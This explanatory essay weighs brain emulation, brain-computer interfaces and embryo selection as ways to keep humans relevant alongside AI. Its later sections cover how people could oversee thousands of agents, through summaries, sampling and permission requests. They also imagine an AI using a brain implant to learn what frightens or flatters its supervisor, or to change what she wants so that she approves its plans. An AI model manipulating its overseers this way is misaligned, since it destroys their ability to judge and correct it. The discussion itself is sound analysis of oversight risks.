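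Researchers can also activate neurons with light and measure the effect on others. A fly brain has 140,000 neurons, which form almost 20 billion ordered pairs, far too many to test. But with the connectome, researchers can test only the roughly 0.01% of pairs that are directly connected. That leaves about two million, which is very laborious but possible.

Learning is harder still. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo written with help from the AI model Claude, says that scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds within milliseconds but know much less about how its connections change over hours and days. To find out, they would have to watch individual synapses throughout an intact brain, but the methods that can resolve synapses across a whole brain destroy the tissue, so they provide only one image.

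Most simulations avoid this problem by keeping the connections fixed. Such a human emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form a lasting memory. An emulation with approximate learning rules would be recognisable, but its emotions and personality might change. Sleep, hormones and many drugs affect learning in real brains, and according to the memo, small errors in the rules would probably act like long-term drug use. The claim that an emulation would keep the original person's values therefore depends on learning, the part of the process that scientists understand least.

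### What simulated flies can do

The fruit fly is the best test so far, because its connectome is complete. In 2024, Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the report on brain emulation, and his colleagues published a model of more than 127,000 neurons in the fly's brain. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses what it has accumulated, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. When neuron *j* fires, its effect on neuron *i* is proportional to

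*W* × *s*ⱼ × *n*ᵢⱼ

Here *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, which comes from the connectome, and *s*ⱼ is +1 if *j* excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. *W* is the same for every synapse in the brain and was the only number the team had to fit. They chose it so that strongly stimulating the fly's sugar sensors would make a neuron that extends the feeding tube fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

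The model then made 164 predictions that researchers could check in real flies, such as which neurons would become active and whether silencing a certain neuron would matter. Of these predictions, 91% were correct. The model also correctly predicted that one group of taste neurons discourages feeding, which nobody had known. This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and it shows that wiring alone contains a lot of information about function.

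However, the tests focused on feeding and cleaning the antennae, behaviors whose circuits scientists already understood well. The model's neurons are all silent until stimulated, whereas many real neurons are always active. The model also has no body and leaves out direct electrical connections between neurons and most of the effects of chemicals like dopamine.

Other groups have simulated the fly's body without its brain. One simulated fly has 67 body segments, walks, makes rapid turns in flight, and sticks to surfaces as real flies do. But an ordinary artificial neural network controls it, trained to imitate recorded flies and to earn rewards. Lifelike movement in a simulated fly may therefore come from conventional AI. Another project, NeuroMechFly, has connected a simulated body to a connectome-based model of the fly's visual system, which is a step towards combining body and brain.

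No simulation yet reproduces a whole fly. Male flies remember being rejected by a female and court less afterwards, and even genetically identical flies differ in habits that last for days, such as a tendency to turn left. An emulation of a particular fly would have to reproduce its memories and its habits. Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing models of several animals on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all of them.

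### The cost of a mouse and a human

Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of the cost of mapping a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues say the latest software has cut the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging. If this holds for an entire mouse brain, the map might cost hundreds of millions of dollars rather than billions. The raw images would still fill about an exabyte, or a million one-terabyte drives.

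A human brain is about 2,400 times larger than a mouse's. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that scanning a human brain with today's electron microscopes would cost around $100 billion. Expansion microscopy might reduce this to about $4 billion, but only if researchers can combine the best method of preparing tissue with much faster microscopes, which nobody has yet done. Finishing within a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and at least a thousand laboratory workers. These are rough calculations by one author and an AI model, and could easily be several times too high or too low.

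Proofreading would have to be almost completely automatic. Experts spent over 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the human sample. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, which is a year's work for about 150 million people.

Running the emulation would also be expensive. The memo estimates that one human brain running at normal speed would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a powerful AI chip, mainly because storing the details of all its synapses takes so much memory. Using a forecast of 40 million such chips worldwide by the end of 2026, it calculates that 1% of them could run about 20 emulations. The first emulated person would thus add little to the world's total thinking, and she might think no faster than before. Emulation would become a powerful form of augmentation only once computing was much cheaper.

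### The argument that emulation research is harmful

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher who supports efforts to raise human intelligence, thinks a successful emulation would probably be worth its risks. The emulation would have enormous power and little connection to the rest of humanity, which would be a strange position for anyone, but it would at least begin with human values. He argues in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026) that the danger comes from what researchers would produce before they succeed.

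He calls these products partial brain emulations. One might be an accurate model of a patch of cortex, or of how a single neuron changes over several weeks. The term covers anything that gives a computer some of what makes human brains powerful, even if it can't speak or think. Neuroscientists will find some parts of the brain much easier to reproduce than others, so partial emulations will come long before a complete one. AI developers are good at turning such discoveries into products and don't need the complete brain to do so. Benson-Tilsen therefore thinks that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would make things worse, by speeding up AI that lacks human values. Most projects that make real progress would end up in that range.

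He doesn't think secrecy would solve this. Emulation would take many people many years, and it would be hard to stop what they learned from spreading. They also couldn't copy a brain without learning how it works, since they would need partial models to test their methods. Even if they could, anyone able to copy a whole brain could copy a useful piece of one.

Machine learning makes the problem worse. When researchers can't measure some property of the neurons, they can let a computer adjust it until the model performs well. In 2024, for example, a team modelling the fly's visual system took the pattern of connections from a connectome but set their strengths by training the model to detect motion in film clips. The trained model reproduced several known properties of the fly's neurons.

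In a human emulation, the same shortcut would combine parts copied from a person with parts trained to be useful. Benson-Tilsen imagines a program that behaves just like a human for 30 seconds but slowly becomes something else as its artificial learning rules take effect. Training a program to be competent is easier than training it to be human, because competence is easier to measure. This is a strong objection to the claim that an emulation would be safe by default. Researchers will be tempted to use machine learning for the part that keeps a person's character stable unless they can measure how human neurons learn.

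His claim about AI capabilities is less certain. He accepts that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far, and attributes this to how little neuroscientists have worked out. One commenter objected that AI companies are progressing rapidly anyway and have little need for brain research. The commenter added that a detailed copy of a brain might not give researchers a theory of intelligence, since they can already see every activation inside today's AI systems and this has not given them one.

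Benson-Tilsen responds that supporters want emulations because they expect a human mind in a computer to do something that AI can't. If they are right, that ability must already be in a computer before the project is finished, and others can take it. This argument works against people who expect emulations to outthink AI, but less well against those who mainly want a mind they can trust, since an emulation could be trustworthy without having any ability that AI companies lack.

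The memo estimates, in an appendix written mostly by Claude, that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AGI forward by only about a day on average. This doesn't really contradict Benson-Tilsen, because his argument is about research that gets close to a human emulation, whereas the estimate allows for the likelihood that the money will achieve little. If a project is too small to speed up AI, it is probably also too small to produce an emulation.

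### Byrnes's defence of connectomics

Byrnes agrees that a project aimed at human emulation would probably do harm by default, but he makes an exception for mapping the brain's wiring (connectomics). He argued in a 2023 post that better connectomics would be good for AI safety, and developed the argument further in the discussion below Benson-Tilsen's essay.

His argument depends on dividing the brain into a cortex that learns and a steering system that supplies its drives. He says that neuroscientists have already studied the cortex's repeating circuitry in thousands of small experiments, so a map of the whole brain would add little. The map would also capture only what an animal has learned by one moment, which reveals little about how it learns.

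Byrnes describes the steering system, by contrast, as a tangle of a few thousand groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as keeping track of loneliness. Scientists carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, so at the present rate they would need centuries to finish. AI developers have little reason to speed this up, since they don't need it to build AGI. A connectome could help researchers decide which groups to study first, though it wouldn't reveal which ones produce compassion. Marblestone and Payne similarly argue in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that existing maps of fragments of the brain leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour.

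Benson-Tilsen is only slightly persuaded. He thinks publishing a connectome would make partial emulations significantly easier to build, and doubts that the part of the brain that is safe to study would teach researchers enough to align an AGI. He also distrusts this type of argument, because AI safety researchers have often justified work that sped up AI by saying it would help safety more, and their funders couldn't tell when this was false. Byrnes replies that past mistakes are a reason to examine such arguments carefully, but not to reject them in advance.

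Their disagreement rests partly on an empirical question about how much a wiring diagram reveals about learning. The fly model gives Byrnes some support, because it predicted how feeding circuits respond but its wiring diagram didn't provide a learning rule. However, fly brains are very different from ours, and a series of maps from animals at different stages of learning might reveal more than a single map. The zebrafish may provide a better test, since Januszewski and Jain report that Google has released a preliminary dataset containing both the wiring and the recorded activity of the same fish.

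Benson-Tilsen lists conditions under which he might support emulation. One is that emulating only the brain's electrical activity, without learning, turns out to be easy and useful. He doubts this, because he expects an emulated person who lasts one minute to be about as useful as a current language model. Another is that AI developers would find partial emulations harder to exploit than he fears. A third is that a company such as Flourish has already discovered the brain's main algorithms but hasn't yet used them to build a dangerous AI. Emulation research would then reveal less that is new, and it might make sense to race to complete a human emulation before anyone builds such an AI.

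### Whether emulation could arrive in time

The web summary of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons might be possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. For humans, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates "a few decades". Byrnes hopes for a basic human connectome around 2040, though it could take until 2050 or later if money is short or the technology proves difficult. Researchers would still have to work out how the neurons behave.

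Most people in this debate expect AGI sooner. The memo's author expects it within 20 years and probably within five to ten. Byrnes puts the chance that it will take more than 20 years below 50%. Benson-Tilsen thinks it probably will take longer than 20 years, but says nobody else agrees with him. If the memo's author is right, even a large increase in funding is unlikely to produce emulation before AGI. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and many of the remaining steps involve slow experiments on living tissue.

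AGI could speed up the rest of the work by automating the proofreading and designing better experiments. It couldn't do much to shorten the time it takes to grow neurons, prepare tissue and scan it. The memo therefore estimates that a human emulation would take at least six months after superintelligent AI arrives, and more likely over a year. By then, people would already have needed another way to make that AI safe.

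Emulation could arrive before AGI if governments stopped AGI research for several decades. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay argued that emulation would then be the safest technology to fund, because researchers could check their progress on mice and monkeys before trying a human. Benson-Tilsen replied that emulation research is a kind of AGI research. Someone could take the algorithms from an emulated mouse, scale them up and train them further, so a government that allowed emulation research might undermine its own ban.

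## Brain-computer interfaces: Neuralink and Merge Labs

A brain-computer interface (BCI) connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain, writing signals into it, or both. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, and Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, are developing BCIs to help patients and, in the longer run, to connect people in general more closely with AI.

### The argument from bandwidth

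Bandwidth is the amount of information a channel can carry per second. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes Musk as saying that Neuralink's long-term purpose is to link brains and computers at high bandwidth, so that people can be "symbiotic with AI". He blamed the hand for the low bandwidth people have now: "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow."

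In a 2017 blog post, which Buntz (2025) quotes in *Altman's rumored brain interface startup chases thought-to-ChatGPT dreams*, Altman wrote about "the merge" of people and machines, which he thought had already started. OpenAI, which Altman runs, has since invested in Merge Labs. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI says it invested because technology becomes more useful each time people gain "a more direct way to express intent", and it promises interfaces with "much higher bandwidth".

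Put as premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. AI systems think and communicate far faster than people.
2. People can direct AI, and understand what it is doing, only as fast as information passes between them and it.
3. The body slows this exchange down, because the brain could send and take in much more than fingers, voice, eyes and ears allow.
4. A BCI could bypass the body and carry much more information.

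If all this is true, a BCI would let people keep up with AI or even merge with it. *Phase Lock* (Pugnet, 2026), a manifesto for BCIs, calls the mismatch "the bandwidth problem" and argues that people are trying to steer AI with keyboards and screens made for an earlier age.

AI writes faster than people do, but the premise that the body is what slows people down is doubtful. It could be false even if the implants work perfectly.

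### From neurons to a cursor or a word

Neuralink's surgeons set an implant into the skull, and a robot inserts flexible threads carrying electrodes into the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand and arm. In many paralysed people, this area still becomes active when they try to move, although the signal no longer reaches the muscles. The electrodes pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses with which neurons signal to one another. Software counts the spikes on each electrode many times a second. A simple decoder then calculates the cursor's horizontal speed:

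speed = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ + *b*

This is an artificial neuron without the final function, and its inputs, the *r*'s, are the latest spike counts. A second set of weights gives the vertical speed.

The software calculates the weights from examples of brain activity recorded while the user was attempting a known movement. Social Capital, an investment firm, describes a calibration of about 20 minutes in which the user imagines particular movements while the software learns which firing patterns go with them. Suppose one electrode picks up 12 spikes when the user tries to move the cursor right and 4 when he tries to move it left. The rule (count − 8) / 4 turns these counts into speeds of +1 and −1. The counts vary from moment to moment, so a single electrode is unreliable. The software combines the counts from all the electrodes, choosing the weights that bring the calculated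 speeds as close as possible to the intended ones. The user also watches the cursor and corrects its errors.

Building a decoder doesn't require a theory of the neural code. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether neurons in the motor cortex represent directions, muscle forces or something else, but the decoder works regardless. Neuroscience contributed more modest knowledge through experiments on monkeys in the early 1980s, which showed that many of these neurons fire most for movements in one particular direction. Engineers learned from this where to put the electrodes and what signals to expect.

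Neuralink now relies on data even more heavily. According to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*, the company trains its models on more than 50,000 hours of participants' recordings. In one experiment, it transferred a model from one participant to another with 99% of the weights unchanged, and the model still did better than the second participant's existing decoder. The company reported this result itself, and it involves only two people. If it holds more widely, different people's motor activity shares a lot, and a computer can find what is shared without anyone having described it.

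A speech decoder works in two stages. Electrodes in the areas that control the lips, tongue and jaw record activity while the person tries to speak, and a network estimates which speech sounds the activity fits. A language model then helps to choose the words that maximise

P(signals | words) × P(words)

The first factor is how well the signals fit those words, and the second is how likely anyone is to say them. Suppose the signals fit "bear" slightly better than "pear", by 60 to 40. After "I'd like to eat a", the language model may assign "pear" 20 times the probability of "bear". Multiplying the two factors gives "pear" a score of 800 against 60 for "bear", so the decoder chooses "pear".

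### Patients, speeds and errors

Neuralink implanted its first patient in January 2024. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a dossier compiled from the company's publications, reports 21 participants by January 2026. In November, Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) quoted the company's figure of more than 30. The US regulator has permitted Neuralink to hold a new trial for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Silverman (2026) points out in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that this permission is not approval of the implant.

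Neuralink has grown more slowly than it planned. According to *Neuralink statistics* on the fan site ElonX, plans shown to investors projected 11 users in 2024 and 27 in 2025, but the actual numbers were 3 and 16. Social Capital reports that Neuralink is aiming for 10,000 implants a year by 2030, but even that would reach few of the people who might want an implant to keep up with AI.

Researchers usually measure cursor control by having the user select one highlighted square after another in a grid. The bit rate is

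log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / seconds

where *N* is the number of squares. (The formula subtracts one because its designers had on-screen keyboards in mind, on which one key deletes mistakes.) In a grid of 14 by 14 squares, each net correct selection counts for about 7.6 bits. Someone who selects 60 squares correctly and 4 wrongly in a minute achieves about 7.1 bits per second.

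According to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, Neuralink's first user reached 4.61 bits per second by March 2024. Neuralink says able-bodied people average 8 to 10 with a mouse, and that several participants have reached this range. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that one of them, Nick, passed 10 in his first week and has used the implant to feed himself with a robot arm. These figures have not been peer reviewed. In a peer-reviewed study, *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click*, a man with electrodes in the speech area of his brain averaged 2.90 bits per second and selected the right target 93% of the time.

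Live in the Future has collected speeds and error rates for text from several academic trials. The table also includes Neuralink's own figure and, for comparison, Zheng and Meister's figures for healthy people.

| Method | Words per minute | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Implant, imagined handwriting (2021) | 18 | 5.9% of characters |
| Implant, typing on an imagined keyboard (2026) | 22 | No wrong words in 81% of test blocks |
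| Neuralink, letters assigned to imagined fingers (2026) | Up to 40 | – |
| Implant, attempted speech (2023) | 62 | 23.8% of words |
| Skilled typist | 120 | – |
| Comfortable speed for a spoken presentation | 160 | – |

An error rate of 23.8% means two or three wrong words in a ten-word sentence. Accuracy has since improved. *Preclinical Research and Neural Signal Stability*, from Paradromics, another implant company, describes a study published in June 2026 in which a man with ALS used a speech implant at home for nearly two years. The implant decoded more than 99% of his words correctly, with no researchers present.

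These people regained abilities they had lost. Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, went back to university after ten years of paralysis. None of these results shows a device raising a healthy person's abilities above normal. At best, brain surgery would give her a cursor about as good as the one she already controls with her hand, and speech much slower than her own. The comparison with a mouse also depends on the test. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured only about 5 to 6 bits per second for an ordinary mouse, in a different task.

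Implants also carry risks that a patient might accept and a healthy person might not. Some of the threads in Arbaugh's brain slipped out of place after his operation. Neuralink changed its procedure. It says the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants, and it reports no serious harm from the device so far.

### Writing information in

Bryan Johnson's Kernel aimed to write neural code as well as read it. Writing is much harder because engineers have no examples of the right answer. They can learn to read an intended movement by asking the user to imagine moving right and recording what the user's neurons do. But to write the ability to play the piano into someone's brain, they would need a recording of that brain playing the piano, which doesn't exist because the person can't play yet.

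Engineers could try copying a pianist's brain activity into another person's brain, but Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why this probably wouldn't work. The pianist's brain controls hands of a particular size and strength, and relies on her sense of touch and her habits of correcting mistakes. All of these would have to match the recipient's. A skill depends on a brain, a body and an instrument working together, and practice adjusts them to one another. Jiang thinks stimulation could speed up this practice but not replace it. He leaves open whether engineers could write facts into a brain.

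Simple sensations are easier, since the person can report what she feels. Stimulating the area of the cortex that processes touch has helped a paralysed person control a robot arm. Cochlear implants send a very crude signal to the hearing nerve, and many users learn to understand speech with them. In both cases the brain does much of the interpreting.

Vision has been more difficult. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that after decades of work on retinal implants, every patient was still legally blind and the main companies had gone out of business. But in a trial published in 2025, a newer retinal implant helped many people with macular degeneration read letters again. Neuralink plans its own vision device, Blindsight, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability* (2026).

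Memory prostheses come closest to writing something more like knowledge into the brain. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues reported a trial with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus for medical reasons. For each patient, the researchers fitted a model of how activity in one part of the hippocampus led to activity in another when the patient successfully stored a picture. They then stimulated the second part with the pattern the model predicted, and the patients' memory for pictures improved by roughly a third. Here too, the researchers fitted a model to data without a full theory of memory. But the stimulation only strengthened memories the patients were already forming. Nobody knows what pattern would make a person remember a picture she has never seen, and finding out would take much more knowledge of how brains represent things.

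### Merge Labs

Electrodes pick up signals only from nearby neurons, and inserting more electrodes damages more tissue. Merge Labs hopes to do without electrodes. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reports that Merge Labs has raised $252 million in seed funding from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video game developer Gabe Newell and others. Its scientific founders include Mikhail Shapiro, known for his work on ultrasound.

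Ultrasound can image a large volume of brain tissue, but it usually detects changes in blood flow, which lag behind the neurons' activity by about a second. That is much too slow for following speech, so Merge intends to combine ultrasound with engineered proteins that strengthen the neurons' signals. The proteins would have to get into the neurons, presumably by gene therapy. Bone also weakens and distorts ultrasound. Live Forever Club's *Merge Labs*, which reproduces the company's launch text, mentions no implants in brain tissue, but this does not rule out a device in or under the skull.

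The Merge Labs launch text describes raising bandwidth by several orders of magnitude, but the company is far from showing that it can. In May 2026, BCI.INTEL's *Merge Ultrasound BCI* listed the device as preclinical, with no published human data. OpenAI expects AI to partly compensate for the weak signals by inferring what the user intends.

Even if Merge succeeds in raising this kind of bandwidth, the argument from bandwidth depends on a different kind, the amount a person can deliberately express or take in. Jiang distinguishes this from the amount of data a device can carry and the amount of information a computer can extract from that data about the brain. Companies can enormously increase the data a device carries without changing how much a person can deliberately express or take in. Paradromics' *Think Fast*, for example, announces a rate of over 200 bits per second, which measures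 the capacity of its device, not how fast a person could use it.

### Ten bits per second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology have estimated, in bits, how fast people can use information. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. To find a person's rate, they work out how many different things the person could have done in a given time and how likely each was. They count only differences that matter to the task. When someone types, for example, hitting a key harder doesn't change the text, so it adds nothing to the rate.

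A skilled typist produces 120 words a minute, or two a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. After a *q*, for instance, a reader learns almost nothing from the *u*. The typist's rate is therefore

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

By the same calculation, a spoken presentation carries about 13 bits per second. The 2023 speech implant, at 62 words a minute, reaches about 5 if we ignore its errors.

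Fingers might be what holds the typist back, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks in which people take in information before they act on it. They used results from champions:

| Task | Possible outcomes | Time to take it in | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | About 2⁶⁵ | 5.5 seconds | 12 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | About 2²²⁶ | 12.74 seconds | 18 |
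| Memorising a string of zeros and ones | 2¹⁴⁶⁷ | 5 minutes | 5 |

The cube is the most useful case because players spend about as long inspecting it as solving it. If slow hands were the problem, inspection would be much faster.

The senses are not the problem either. Each of the 6 million cone cells in an eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so together they can transmit about 1.6 billion. People use about one in every hundred million of these bits. Why they use so few is unknown. Zheng and Meister suspect that the brain inherited its habit of doing one thing at a time from early animals, which used their nervous systems to steer towards food and could only be in one place at a time.

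"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" uses the term "the Musk illusion" for the belief that our inner life is much faster than what we can express. People could think any one of a thousand things in the next second, so they feel as if they could think them all. The paper predicts that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that a telephone would serve him as well as an implant. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

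Results from BCIs fit this prediction so far. Neuralink's best users perform about as well as people with a mouse, and a system that needs no surgery has reached nearly the same rate. In *High-Density EEG Enables the Fastest Visual Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025), users looked at one of up to 200 targets on a screen while EEG recorded the brain's response. The best user reached 586 bits per minute, or 9.8 per second. The theoretical peak was about 61 per second, but this leaves out the time people need to move their eyes. The agreement between these rates could be partly a coincidence, since all these tasks involve choosing targets on a screen, and a random target carries more information than a predictable letter.

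### How firm the limit is

Ten bits per second is a rough figure. Zheng and Meister's own survey includes 39 bits per second for speech in 17 languages, 28 to 45 for reading, and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. A better interface might therefore make someone who types at 10 bits per second several times faster. But to keep up with AI, people would need to be a hundred or a thousand times faster.

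Another objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what brains do. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the unconscious control of movement would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he accepted the low figure for conscious tasks. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, if each of 14 joints can be in one of ten positions and the description is updated ten times a second. Angle works for Paradromics, so he has an interest in high-bandwidth devices. His calculation shows how much a body could do, while the 10-bit estimate is about how much of this a person chooses from moment to moment. The lower figure is the relevant one for supervising AI, because a supervisor has to make choices.

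Angle is more persuasive about why patients need powerful implants. A BCI may have to record a huge amount of neural activity to find a few bits of intention, just as a speed camera takes a detailed photograph to read the few characters on a licence plate. He also objects to Zheng and Meister's suggestion that most paralysed people could simply tell a robot to bring them a beer, because many would rather move the arm themselves. He imagines a game in which the player throws a basketball into the left hoop for a cat and the right hoop for a dog. The decision is one bit, but a player who only said "left" and watched a robot throw would miss most of the fun. These are good reasons to build better BCIs for patients, but they don't show that people can think faster.

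Jiang raises the possibility that the brain contains a faster stream of plans or meanings that never reaches behaviour. Existing measurements can't rule this out, because they all require the person to do something eventually. He doubts that the stream is thousands of times faster. Brain rhythms have kept nearly the same tempo across mammals whose brain volumes differ several thousandfold, perhaps because muscles set the pace. A brain that evolved to control a body would have had little use for plans that ran far ahead of the body's movements.

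This makes the third premise, that the body is the bottleneck, unlikely to be true of healthy people. It is true of people who can't move or speak, which is why BCIs help them so much.

### Reading what 30,000 agents write

Even if a BCI did make people ten times faster, they couldn't follow everything that AI writes. Take 30,000 AI agents, a figure that Anthropic gave in September 2026. Assume that each agent writes 50 tokens a second without a break, that a token is 0.75 words on average, and that a person reads 4 words a second. The number of people needed to read it all is

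30,000 × 50 × 0.75 / 4 ≈ 280,000

If reading became ten times faster, it would still take about 28,000 people. Both figures assume that people read 24 hours a day. With a 40-hour week, they become about 1.2 million and 120,000. The speeds are round numbers, and real agents also spend time waiting for programs to run, so the true figures could be several times lower.

On these assumptions, it takes nine readers to keep up with one agent, while the faster reader can just about keep up with an agent on her own. She would be taking in 200 bits per second, four times the highest rate in Zheng and Meister's survey. The gain would disappear if the agents' total output doubled three or four times.

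Developers already have methods that take less work than reading everything. Summaries one-thousandth as long as the records would cut the number of readers needed to about 280, but an AI would have to write them and might leave out what matters. People can also read a random sample. If one record in a thousand contains something alarming, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one such record. If only one record in a million does, the chance is 0.3%. The methods work better together. For example, people can check some of the summaries against the full records.

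Sampling finds problems after they have happened. For dangerous actions, a developer can make the agent wait for permission, which takes very little bandwidth because each answer is a single bit. If each of the 30,000 agents asked once an hour and each decision took a minute, 500 people could answer them all. Deciding whether to say yes is the difficult part, because the plan may be too complicated to judge in a minute or may depend on ideas people have no words for. A higher-bandwidth channel would deliver the plan sooner but would not make it easier to understand.

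### Who controls whom

Pugnet contrasts "alignment-by-control", which constrains AI from outside, with "alignment-by-integration", which connects human values and intentions to it directly. He thinks control can last only a few more years. One of his proposals is to train AI on brain signals, but these, like other human feedback, are unreliable when people overlook mistakes. Another is to widen the channel between brains and AI. How this would affect human control depends on what passes through the channel and in which direction.

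A device that only reads the brain could help people express their decisions more quickly and precisely, but much of the speed comes from AI that guesses what the user means. The decoder that corrected "bear" to "pear" would make the same correction for someone who meant "bear". According to Tesla Mag, in October 2026 Neuralink's engineers let a man who had lost his speech start an AI agent by imagining the words "Hey Neuralink" and a task, which the agent then carried out on his computer. This is a real gain in independence for a paralysed man. But controlling powerful AI this way would leave most of the decisions to the AI, just as typing the same few words would.

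Reading brain activity also exposes things the person hasn't decided to express. Jiang writes that a better interface could detect states such as attention, emotion, fatigue and words the person considered and rejected. He argues that a decoded state should count as her communication only if she selects and confirms it. An AI with access to these states could learn which arguments frighten or flatter her before she says anything.

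Writing to the brain threatens human control of AI more than reading from it does. Stimulation deep in the brain can change a patient's mood. If an AI could do this to the person supervising it, it could get her approval by changing what she wants, and she might not notice. An attacker who broke into the device could do the same. Pugnet assumes that integration will carry human values into the machine, but a two-way channel would also let the machine's goals influence the human, and the machine would be faster and perhaps more capable.

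Some people may feel that they have no choice but to get an implant. Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes investors who expect people to be willing, and perhaps compelled, to augment their brains. Someone who needs an implant for her job can't easily remove it if she stops trusting the company, and some blind patients were left with unsupported retinal implants in their eyes after the makers went out of business. A developer who wanted a BCI mainly to keep humans in control could build one that only reads brain activity, store the recordings where no AI can train on them, and require the user to deliberately confirm any important command. Those confirmations would take away some of the speed that the user got the implant for.

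## Embryo selection and gene editing for higher intelligence

If the brain limits how fast people think, a faster connection to a computer won't make anyone smarter. Some people who worry about AI therefore want to change the brain by selecting embryos or editing their genes. They hope some of these children will grow up able to solve alignment.

### Smarter people to solve alignment

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligent AI built with today's methods would kill everyone. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement, they say that alignment is probably solvable, but that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only seems right. They compare these researchers to alchemists who fooled themselves into thinking they could make gold. Handing the problem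 to an AI wouldn't help, they argue, because an AI able to solve it would be smart enough to be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer. They suggest that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein might notice when they were fooling themselves, and expect an idea to work only when it would.

These people would only have to design a safe AI before anybody built an unsafe one. They wouldn't have to keep up with an AI, as Johnson and Musk want humans to do. The argument assumes that more intelligent people judge their own ideas better, which is doubtful. Isaac Newton spent decades on alchemy. Chemists gave it up after many experiments, and Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers who can manage with much less correction from experiments.

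Benson-Tilsen, who opposes research on brain emulation, compares ways of producing highly intelligent people in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). His goal is many people seven standard deviations above average, which is an IQ of 205 on the usual scale and far beyond what tests can measure. About one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance. He says the numbers in his comparison are made up, but he clearly prefers one route.

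| Route | Benson-Tilsen's assessment |
|---|---|
| Make a baby from a cell with many gene variants that favour high IQ (germline engineering) | "This is the way that will work" |
| Edit the genes in an adult's brain | Two or three standard deviations at best, because the brain has already developed |
| Connect distant brain areas, or two people's brains, with electrodes | Connecting areas within one brain would probably take over a million connections, and implants have fewer than 10,000 |
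| Transplant neurons grown in a laboratory | Risky surgery, and nobody can grow good enough neurons |
| Drugs, brain training and ordinary brain-computer interfaces | Too weak |

### Scores that predict without explaining

*SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026) is a post about a fund that planned to give $2–4 million to such projects that year. In it, Benson-Tilsen distinguishes two strategies. One is to work out what makes brains intelligent and add more of it. He prefers the other, which is to copy what already exists in nature by finding out which gene variants intelligent people tend to have.

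The tool for copying nature is a polygenic score. Researchers collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people and estimate how much the average result changes with each copy of a variant. An embryo's score is then

score = *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *β*ₘ*x*ₘ

where each *x* is the number of copies the embryo has of one variant (0, 1 or 2) and *β* is the estimated effect of one copy. This is a weighted sum, like the decoder that turns a patient's spikes into the speed of a cursor. Nobody needs to know whether a variant affects synapses, blood vessels or a child's patience with tests.

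This ignorance has an advantage for safety. As Benson-Tilsen points out, engineers can't use a score to build a brain from scratch, so AI developers could do little with it. Editing genes in adult brains would require more neuroscience. Researchers would have to know which variants act only in childhood and which tissues matter most, and foresee any harm to the person's mind.

### The gain from choosing one embryo

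In in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body. It can take a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA, and transfer the embryo with the highest score to the womb. The expected gain over a random choice, in IQ points, is

E[max of *n* standard normals] × 15 × √(*R*²/2)

The first factor is how far the best of *n* embryos lies above the average, in standard deviations. *R*² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts in the population. Dividing it by two allows for the fact that siblings have the same parents, so their genes vary only about half as much as those of strangers. For ten embryos and an *R*² of 0.05, the gain is

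1.54 × 15 × √0.025 ≈ 3.6 points

More embryos add little. With a thousand, the first factor is 3.24, so the gain only about doubles.

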